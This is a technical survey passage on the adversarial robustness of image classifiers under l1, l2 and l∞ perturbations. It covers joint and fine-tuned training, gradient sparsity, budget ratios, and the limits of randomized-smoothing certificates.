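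If the norms did not conflict, one network could match the best single-norm result for each norm and reach a union accuracy of 71.8%. Joint training reached only 52.4%. Part of the shortfall comes from weak attacks during training, because the jointly trained networks also learned brightness thresholds, which kept the gradient-based attacks from finding l1 and l2 perturbations.

On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh tested l∞ and l1 but not l2, with budgets of 4/255 for l∞ and 7.8 for l1. The l∞-trained network kept 71.0% accuracy in l∞ and 16.4% in l1, while the l1-trained network kept 53.4% in l∞ and 66.2% in l1. The best joint network kept 65.7% in l∞ and 62.5% in l1, with a union accuracy of 61.1%. Union accuracy could have been 66.2% without any conflict between the norms, so combining them lowered it by about 5 points, much less than on MNIST.

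The jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks classified all their training images correctly. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised more because they failed to find features that are robust in both norms. If so, the drop in performance from joint training may come from learning with limited data rather than from a geometric obstacle around each image.

They also attacked the best joint network with mixtures of the two perturbation types, such as half of an l1 perturbation plus half of an l∞ one. Mixing doesn't help an attacker if the boundary is flat, and here it lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. This suggests that the boundary is nearly flat between the l1 and l∞ perturbations, which differ even more in shape than l2 and l∞ perturbations do. The result is therefore some evidence for the shared-piece claim.

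### How the training norm changes the normal vector

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, worked out the effect of adversarial training when the perturbations are small. If g is the gradient of the loss at an image, an l∞ attack with budget ε raises the loss by about ε·‖g‖_1, and an l2 attack with the same budget raises it by about ε·‖g‖_2. Training on half clean and half attacked images has the same effect as adding a penalty of half this increase to the ordinary loss.

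The two penalties affect small weights differently. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses single-layer networks, in which each input feature has one weight. Under l∞ training, each update pulls a weight away from zero in proportion to how well its feature predicts the label, and pulls it back in proportion to ε, regardless of the weight's size. A weight therefore tends to shrink to zero if its feature's average association with the label is weaker than ε.

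By the same calculation, an l2 attack pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size. The pull fades as the weight shrinks, so weak features keep small weights instead of disappearing. l∞ training should therefore give sparser normal vectors than l2 training.

#### A contrary measurement

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared norms on small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the choice of norm made almost no difference. They used l1 and l2 gradient penalties, l2 and l∞ attacks, and several training strengths. When they plotted each network's average l1 gradient norm against its average l2 gradient norm, the points fell almost exactly on one line, whatever the training method. They concluded that protecting a network against attacks in one norm also protects it against attacks in others.

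In the comparison by Scionis and colleagues, l2-trained CIFAR-10 networks had about twice the conversion factor of l∞-trained ones. This difference counts against the all-networks claim, which would be close to true for a given image size if gradients were equally dense in all networks.

Training strength may explain the difference. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues studied barely visible perturbations and tested their networks at an l∞ budget of 0.5% of the brightness range, or about 1.3/255. Chalasani and colleagues argue that l∞ training removes only features weaker than its budget. If so, a small budget would leave the density almost unchanged.

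The averages may also hide differences. The loss gradient is tiny at images the network classifies correctly with high confidence, so the averages depend mostly on images it misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. The conversion factor depends instead on the normal vector at the decision boundary near each image.

#### Evidence that l∞ training makes gradients sparser

Chalasani and colleagues measured the sparsity of attributions in deep networks, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the network's output. They used the Gini index, which is 0 if all contributions are equal in size and close to 1 if a few pixels account for nearly all of the total. l∞ training raised the average index by 0.06 to 0.08 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and by 0.08 on CIFAR-10. Penalising the l1 norm of the network's weights raised it by only 0.02 on CIFAR-10, so penalising the weights of a deep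 network is not a good substitute for penalising its input gradient.

The Gini index is 0.41 for normally distributed weights and 0.50 for Laplace-distributed weights, whose conversion factor is 11% lower. A rise of 0.08 is therefore consistent with a lower factor but too small to halve it. However, the CIFAR-10 training was mild and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.6 points. Attributions also depend on the pixel values, so they measure the gradient's density only indirectly.

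*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) varied the training budget for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. As the budget rose, the gradient's average l1 norm fell and a larger share of its entries lay below fixed thresholds. That share alone can't show a change in density, because halving every entry would also raise it without changing the density. Another sparsity measure in the paper's appendix showed the same trend.

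The shape of l2 perturbations gives clearer evidence. *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* (2021) compares l2 PGD perturbations of the same average length, 0.83, on an unprotected network and an l∞-trained one. The largest change to a single pixel value averaged 0.075 (9% of the length) on the unprotected network and 0.200 (24%) on the l∞-trained one. If the decision boundary were a randomly oriented plane in 3072 dimensions, the largest change would be about 7% of the length. The 24% is close to the 20% implied by the 2021 medians for two l∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks. Since l2 attacks follow the gradient, l∞ training appears to concentrate the gradient on fewer pixels.

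*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) seems to contradict this, because attacks close to the l1 norm changed more pixels after adversarial training. But adversarial training also moves the boundary farther away, and an attacker may then use up the brightness range of the most influential pixels and have to change others too. So attacks can become less sparse even if the normal vector becomes sparser.

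### The optimiser also favours a norm

The conversion factor can also depend on the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. In *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) studied linear classifiers on data that a plane can separate perfectly. If there are more input dimensions than training examples, infinitely many planes separate the data, and the optimiser determines which one training approaches.

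They considered three optimisers:

- Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient entry, and approaches the plane with the largest smallest l2 distance to the training inputs.
- Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry, and does the same for l∞ distance.
- Sign gradient descent changes all weights by the same amount, and does the same for l1 distance.

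For example, suppose the training set contains (2, 1) in one class and (−2, −1) in the other, and the boundary passes through the origin. If the weights start at zero, coordinate descent changes only the first weight, gradient descent keeps the weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and sign gradient descent keeps them equal. All three resulting classifiers label both inputs correctly, but their boundaries differ.

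| Optimiser | Weights (up to scale) | l∞ radius | l2 radius | Conversion factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 1.67 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| Sign gradient descent | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 2.12 | 1.41 |

Two classifiers trained on the same data with the same loss can therefore have different factors even without adversarial training. The theorem describes the limit of very long training with an exponential loss, and deep image networks are far from linear, so the effect may be much weaker in practice. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) combines the two influences by training networks against several norms at once with the optimisers SGD, AdamW and Muon.

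### How much short fine-tuning recovers

Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, found that a network's accuracy can drop sharply between norms without the network having learned the wrong features for the second norm or needing retraining from scratch. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 that had been trained against l∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, using three passes through the training data. The table gives the results for two of their five methods.

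| Training | l∞, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 | l1, 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ only | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Then the most damaging of all three norms | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% |
| Then only l1 and l∞ | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% |

l∞ training already gives considerable l2 robustness. The network keeps 59.8% accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.5, where attackers can fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on nearly every image. Croce and Hein also observed transfer from l2 training to l∞. The severe conflict is between l∞ and l1, and even there a short fine-tuning raises accuracy from 7.7% to almost 50%.

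Extreme norm Adversarial Training (E-AT), in the last row, raises l2 accuracy by 8 points without using an l2 attack, as much as the methods that do use one. Croce and Hein expected this because, for a linear classifier, robustness at both extremes guarantees some robustness in between. On ImageNet, a single pass of fine-tuning made an l∞-trained network robust in all three norms.

Fine-tuning with E-AT almost certainly raised the conversion factor. The usual budgets, 8/255 in l∞ and 0.5 in l2, are about equally demanding for an l∞-trained network. If the factor had stayed the same, accuracy should have moved in the same direction in both norms, but it fell by about 4 points in l∞ and rose by 8 in l2. In Scionis and colleagues' comparison, the network trained jointly for three norms also had a higher factor, about 31, than the l∞-trained networks.

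After E-AT, 44.3% of images withstood the l∞ attack and 42.2% withstood the l∞, l2 and l1 attacks, so about 95% of the images robust in l∞ were also robust in the other two norms. An image far from the decision boundary in one norm is therefore usually far from it in the others. This finding is weaker than the one-network claim, which requires the distances to be proportional.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

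Recent work has made networks more robust across norms but hasn't removed the gap between single-norm and union accuracy. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) compares six methods for training networks to resist several kinds of attack. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses a mixture-of-experts network, which sends each image to specialised subnetworks, and compares it with two earlier methods.

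| Work | Images | Measure | Before or earlier methods | After or new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* | CIFAR-10 | Average over lp attacks | 31.1% | 52.9–54.0% |
| *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* | CIFAR-100 | Average over lp attacks | 19.0% | 28.6–29.9% |
| *Robust CurveMoE* | CIFAR-100 | Union of l1, l2 and l∞ | 15.2% and 15.9% | 18.2% |
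| *Robust CurveMoE* | ImageNet-100 | Union of l1, l2 and l∞ | 35.8% and 37.5% | 39.7% |

On CIFAR-10, all six methods raised the average by about 22 points, and the best and worst differed by only about one point. So training against several attacks matters far more than the method used to combine them.

*Generalist++* (2025) reports a "union" that is in fact the average of the l2 and l∞ accuracies, so it is not comparable to a true union, which is the share of images that withstand both attacks. For the network that Croce and Hein fine-tuned with E-AT, the average would be 56.2%, while the union is at most 44.3%.

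*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from RobustBench and found that robust accuracy was 12.3 points lower when averaged over several norms than in l∞ alone, and 23.5 points lower in the worst norm. For l∞-trained networks, the worst norm was consistently l1. These results are strong evidence against judging robustness from l∞ alone, but they don't show a similar gap between l∞ and l2. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, l∞-trained networks often have higher robust accuracy in l2 than in l∞, as Croce and Hein's network did.

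### Budgets and the apparent trade-off

The clearest result in favour of l2 training comes from Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested each against 32 attacks, including l1, l2 and l∞ attacks, elastic distortions and changes to JPEG-compressed images. Compared with l∞ training, l2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against l∞ attacks and higher accuracy against all the other attacks. They suggested that l2 may be the more effective norm to train against.

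In that comparison, each l2 training budget was 300 times the l∞ budget. The random-plane factor for images of that size is 310, so a randomly tilted plane would be about equally robust to the two attacks. After adjusting for image size, most other studies use a much lower ratio. *S2O* (2026), which tests a ResNet-18 trained for several norms on CIFAR-10, uses higher ratios. A random plane would have a value of 0.80 in the last column of the table.

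| Study | Images | l2 budget / l∞ budget | Ratio / √n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schott and colleagues | MNIST | 5 | 0.18 |
| Tramèr and Boneh | MNIST | 6.7 | 0.24 |
| Croce and Hein | CIFAR-10 | 16 | 0.29 |
| Kang and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | 300 | 0.77 |
| *S2O*, l∞ 8/255 and l2 1.5 | CIFAR-10 | 48 | 0.86 |
| Simon-Gabriel and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 55 | 1.00 |
| *S2O*, l∞ 2/255 and l2 0.5 | CIFAR-10 | 64 | 1.15 |

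The choice of ratio between the l2 and l∞ budgets can reverse the apparent result. In measurements from 2021, an l∞-trained CIFAR-10 network had median radii of 0.032 in l∞ and 0.61 in l2, while an l2-trained network had 0.024 and 0.91. Robust accuracy is above 50% whenever the budget is smaller than the median radius.

| Budgets | l∞-trained network | l2-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| l∞ 8/255, l2 0.5 | Above 50% in both norms | Above 50% only in l2 |
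| l∞ 5/255, l2 0.75 | Above 50% only in l∞ | Above 50% in both norms |

With the customary budgets, robustness seems to transfer from l∞ training to l2 but not the other way. With the same networks but a smaller l∞ budget and a larger l2 budget, it seems to transfer only from l2 training to l∞. The choice of budgets may also explain why l2 training looked so good to Kang and colleagues, whose ratio between the two budgets is closer to the factor of an l2-trained network than to that of an l∞-trained one.

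Some pairs of budgets make one of the tests redundant. In the last row of the table of studies, an l∞ perturbation of 2/255 has an l2 length of at most 0.43, within the l2 budget of 0.5. Any image that a model classifies correctly under every permitted l2 perturbation is therefore also classified correctly under every permitted l∞ perturbation, so the union accuracy depends only on l2 and l1.

The l2-trained network has twice the conversion factor of the l∞-trained network, so an l2 budget and an l∞ budget that are equally hard for one network will not be equally hard for the other.

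## Guarantees carried from one norm to the other

If a proof guarantees that no l2 perturbation of length up to R changes a classifier's answer, it also covers l∞ perturbations, but only up to R/√n. For CIFAR-10, a certified l2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an l∞ radius of 2.3/255. The random-plane factor would give 2.9/255, but it describes typical boundaries, and a guarantee has to hold for every boundary consistent with the proof.

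### What a certified radius implies in the other norm

A certified l2 radius of R means that the decision boundary lies outside an l2 ball of radius R around the input, but it doesn't determine the boundary's orientation. The classifier might be the pixel-summing one, whose l∞ radius could then be exactly R/√n, so R alone can't guarantee a larger l∞ radius.

Converting an l∞ guarantee to l2 is even less useful at the usual budgets. A certified l∞ radius of 8/255 guarantees an l2 radius of only 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual l2 budget.

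If someone could prove that the boundary was flat and that its normal vector had a density of at most 0.85, a certified l2 radius of 0.5 would guarantee an l∞ radius of 2.7/255. For a deep network, that would take a separate proof around each image.

If the boundary is flat and the l2 certificate is exact, R/√n equals the true l∞ radius multiplied by the density. This guaranteed radius is 80% of the true radius for a random plane, but about a third of it for the l∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks in the 2021 measurements. For one of those networks, even an exact l2 certificate at the median distance of 0.61 would guarantee 2.8/255 in l∞, whereas the attacks needed about 8/255. A small l∞ radius proved this way is therefore weak evidence that the boundary is close.

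### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into one with a certified l2 radius. It works in four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Run the base classifier on each copy and count the votes for each class.
3. Return the class with the most votes.
4. From the counts, calculate a lower limit p_A on the winning class's probability and an upper limit p_B on the runner-up's.

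Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within an l2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.25, the winning class has a probability of 97.7% and the runner-up has the other 2.3%, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2 and −2, and R is 0.5.

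Moving the image moves the cloud of noisy copies with it. For given vote shares, the winner loses votes fastest if the base classifier's boundary is a plane perpendicular to the movement. A plane with 97.7% of the cloud on one side is 2σ from the cloud's centre, so the image must move 2σ before the vote is tied. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so only the length of the movement matters. If nothing else is known about the base classifier, the guaranteed region is therefore exactly an l2 ball.

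The vote shares are estimates, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) used 100,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. With those settings, R can't exceed about 3.8σ, even if every copy gets the same label. On CIFAR-10, certifying an l∞ radius of 8/255 through the √n rule requires an l2 radius of 1.74, so σ must be at least 0.46, nearly half the brightness range. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, σ would have to be at least 3.2.

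The √n loss is tolerable at smaller budgets. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 test images at an l∞ radius of 2/255, using σ = 0.12 and dividing the l2 radius by √n. None of the six earlier methods in their comparison certified as many, and the second-best method also used smoothing. An image passed only if the classifier correctly labeled at least about 99.985% of its noisy copies.

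### Why a different kind of noise doesn't help

Several papers from 2020 explain why noise that fills a cube fails to give similar guarantees against l∞ attacks, although it might seem suited to them. Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other noise distributions would give such guarantees in other norms.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered any symmetric, continuous noise that is independent for each pixel value. Their proof uses a base classifier that sums the n pixel values. If the noise on each value has standard deviation σ, it mostly cancels in the sum, leaving a total of around σ√n. An l∞ attacker who adds ε to every value shifts the sum by ε·n, so an ε of a few times σ/√n outweighs the noise.

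The shape of the noise hardly matters in this argument, because a sum of thousands of independent terms is close to Gaussian. If the two leading classes have 97.7% and 2.3% of the votes, Kumar and colleagues' bound is only 2.3 times the radius that Gaussian noise of the same strength certifies. The bound is looser when the vote is nearly unanimous. Kumar and colleagues also proved a tighter bound, within a constant factor of the Gaussian certificate, for a narrower family that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise.

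Uniform noise, which fills a cube, is much worse than Gaussian noise. If it changes each value by up to the full brightness range in either direction, the certified l∞ radius is below 2/n, or 0.17/255 for CIFAR-10. An l∞ attack of 8/255 shifts this cube slightly in all 3072 coordinates, and the old and new cubes then share less than 10⁻²⁰ of their volume. A base classifier could therefore treat the noisy copies of the original and attacked images completely differently.

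#### Noise that is not independent

Blum and colleagues dropped the independence assumption. They proved that if a noise distribution certifies an l∞ radius of ε for every base classifier, its variance must grow in proportion to n for 99% of the pixel values, so its standard deviation must grow as √n.

The proof has two steps. First, shifting the noise by any permitted perturbation must barely change its distribution. Otherwise, some region of input space would gain or lose a lot of probability, and a base classifier whose vote depended on that region would change the answer. Second, at least n/2 mutually perpendicular perturbations have an l∞ norm of ε and an l2 length of at least ε·√(n/2). The noise must be wide compared with that length in each of these directions, and summing over them gives the bound.

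Blum and colleagues concluded that dividing an l2 certificate by √n is almost optimal for smoothing, and that the noise will eventually drown out the image. But their theorem gives a rate of growth, and they did not try to optimise its constants. To certify 8/255 for every CIFAR-10 image whose winning class leads by more than 50 percentage points, the theorem requires an average noise level of only 0.087, which many classifiers can tolerate. Blum and colleagues also say that independent noise for each pixel value must be heavy-tailed, although their appendix shows that sufficiently wide Gaussian noise is enough.

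One of their experiments also suggests that a classifier can remain useful under stronger noise. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 48 × 48 and 64 × 64 pixels and raised σ in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The certified l∞ accuracy curves stayed similar. An enlarged image repeats the same information over more pixels, so a network can average out some of the extra noise. The √n growth is harmful if the added pixels carry fine detail that the classifier needs.

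#### Noise that depends on the image

The most general limit comes from Yang and colleagues, who allowed the noise distribution to vary with the input in any way. They proved that the certifiable l∞ radius still shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n if the certificate uses only the vote probabilities and the scheme meets an accuracy condition.

Smoothing can be treated as a map from images to probability distributions. To be robust, the map must send nearby images to similar distributions. To be accurate, it must send images at distance 1 or more to distributions that some classifier can tell apart.

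In l∞, these requirements conflict. Changing one pixel value by 1 is a step of length 1, and so is changing all n values by 1. Between probability distributions, n steps of equal size with random signs typically add up to a distance on the order of √n steps. The map must therefore distort some distances by a factor on the order of √n.

The accuracy condition is demanding for photographs, although Yang and colleagues call it very mild. With brightness between 0 and 1, two images are at l∞ distance 1 if a single pixel value changes from 0 to 1, and classifying photographs does not require telling such images apart. On a 224 × 224 photograph, Gaussian noise with σ = 3.2 largely hides such a change, but two photographs that differ by 0.5 at every value are about 60 standard deviations apart. The theorem leaves open whether a scheme could certify a larger l∞ radius by discarding information about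 individual pixels.

The same work shows that when the vote is close, the best noise shape for l1 attacks is a cube. For l∞ attacks it is a complicated polytope, which a sphere approximates well in high dimensions. In the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, spherical noise also beat cube-shaped noise against l∞ attacks. *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) develops a method that certifies robustness under any lp norm with a whole-number p, and likewise finds that the certifiable radius shrinks in high dimensions as p increases.

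### Possible ways around the limit

One way to avoid these limits is to use more information about the base classifier than a single set of vote probabilities. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) covers double sampling, which also counts votes under a second noise distribution. If the base classifier is almost always right on noisy copies within a suitable distance, double sampling can certify an l2 radius that grows as √n. Dividing by √n then gives an l∞ radius that doesn't shrink with image size.

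Another approach is to reduce the number of dimensions, as Blum and colleagues suggested. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds the noise in a low-dimensional space that leaves out features that attackers can exploit but that barely vary in the data. This can enlarge the certified region, but it doesn't necessarily remove the √n factor. If overall brightness is one of the remaining features, an l∞ attacker can still move the image an l2 distance of ε·√n along it.

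*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) concludes that the l2 radius shrinks as the input dimension n grows, because its upper bound on the radius contains a factor of 5/√n. But for Gaussian noise of fixed strength σ, the bound's other factor is the radius of a ball that contains most of the noise, which grows as σ√n. The bound therefore stays near 5σ for any image size, and the √n loss appears only when the l2 radius is converted to an l∞ radius.

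*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) analyses a problem created by adapting the noise level to each image. In high dimensions, even slightly different noise levels are easy to tell apart. For CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 1 has an l2 length of about 55, give or take 0.7, and noise with σ = 0.8 has a length of about 44. A base classifier's vote could therefore change with the noise level even if the image stayed the same. Gaussian smoothing with its l2 certificate remains a standard starting point, for example in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026).

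### Combining an l1 guarantee with an l∞ guarantee

Guarantees in two norms can together imply much more than either one alone. In their 2019 work on provable robustness, Croce and Hein asked what l2 radius is guaranteed if a classifier's prediction does not change anywhere in an l1 ball of radius ε₁ or an l∞ cube of half-width ε_∞. For CIFAR-10, they later used ε₁ = 12 and ε_∞ = 8/255.

| What is known | Guaranteed l2 radius |
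|---|---|
| l∞ radius 8/255 | 0.031 |
| l1 radius 12 | 0.217 |
| Both, for any classifier | 0.218 |
| Both, for a linear classifier | 0.614 |

For an arbitrary classifier, the second guarantee adds almost nothing. A perturbation that changes one pixel value by 8/255 and all the others by about 1/255 lies on the edge of both regions, at an l2 length of only 0.218, and the decision boundary could pass just beyond that point.

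A flat boundary can't pass there, because it would have to cut through the ball or the cube. If a plane has both regions on one side, it also has their convex hull on that side, meaning every point on a straight line between points of the two regions. Croce and Hein's theorem gives the largest l2 ball inside the convex hull:

r_2 ≥ ε₁ / √(ε₁/ε_∞ − α + α²)

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε_∞. Here ε₁/ε_∞ is 382.5 and α is 0.5, so the radius is 12/√382.25, or 0.614. Croce and Hein's later paper on fine-tuning prints 0.6178 for the same calculation, which is slightly too high.

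The distance formulas for planes give almost the same result in one line. A plane's l1 radius is the score divided by the largest weight, and its l∞ radius is the score divided by the sum of the weights' sizes. The sum of the squared weights can't exceed the product of the largest weight and that sum, so

r_2 ≥ √(r_1 · r_∞)

which is also 0.614 to three decimal places. If 12 and 8/255 are a plane's exact radii, its conversion factor is between 19.6 and 55, whereas knowing the l∞ radius alone allows anything from 1 to 55.4. The l1 radius helps because it limits how much of the classifier's decision can depend on a single pixel value.

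#### Why the argument needs local linearity

A ReLU network is linear only within small regions of input space, and its decision boundary can bend into the gap between the ball and the cube. Croce and Hein's guarantee for networks therefore uses the distance to the edge of the image's linear region when that edge is closer than the decision boundary. The guaranteed radius may be tiny for a network with many small regions.

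They conjectured that the larger radius would still hold approximately for deep networks, and tested this by fine-tuning an l∞-trained ResNet-18 with several pairs of l1 and l∞ budgets. Every pair gave an l2 radius of about 0.62 under the linear formula, but between 0.13 and 0.44 under the formula for arbitrary classifiers. The networks' l2 robustness curves were similar, as the linear formula predicts. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because all the networks started with the same l2 robustness and were fine-tuned for only three passes. The robustness was also measured with attacks, which can't certify a radius.

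### Training for certificates in several norms

Croce and Hein used the theorem to design a training penalty, MMR-Universal, that pushes both the decision boundary and the edges of the linear region away from each training image in l1 and l∞. They then checked the networks with separate verification methods, which on CIFAR-10 covered perturbations of up to 2 in l1, 0.1 in l2 and 2/255 in l∞.

Their small network had 53.0% ordinary accuracy, and the verifiers certified 35.4% of the test images in all three norms. It misclassified 63.8% under attack, so its true robust accuracy can't exceed 36.2%. An adversarially trained network withstood the attacks on more images, 42.9%, but the verifiers certified none of them.

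*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) used larger budgets in l2 and l∞ but a smaller one in l1. Its training method calculates the range of values that each layer can produce from a small box of inputs around a perturbed image. It rewards the network if the correct class's lowest possible score exceeds every other class's highest. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

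| Training | Ordinary accuracy | l∞, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 | l1, 1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| l2 | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| l2 and l∞, weighted sum of losses | 51.3% | 23.9% | 34.0% | 38.6% | 21.4% |
| l2 and l∞, with aligned margins | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| l∞, then fine-tuning for both | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

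The last two methods also push the network toward similar safety margins for l2 and l∞ perturbations of the same image. Fine-tuning raised the union from 3.5% to 29.3% but lowered ordinary accuracy by about 12 points. After fine-tuning, almost every image with an l∞ certificate also had certificates in the other two norms.

The l2-trained network's certified l∞ accuracy of zero depends on the l∞ budget. By the √n rule, each of its l2 certificates at 0.5 is also an l∞ certificate at 2.3/255, so its certified l∞ accuracy at that smaller budget is at least 56.5%.

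The l∞-trained network's 6.0% in l2 is far below the 59.8% accuracy that Croce and Hein's l∞-trained ResNet-18 kept under attack at the same l2 budget, which was higher than its 48.1% at 8/255 in l∞. The two networks have different designs and training, so the comparison is rough. A verifier can also fail to certify an image even if no perturbation within the budget changes its label, so Jiang and colleagues' low figure doesn't establish that l∞ training leaves typical images close to the boundary in l2.
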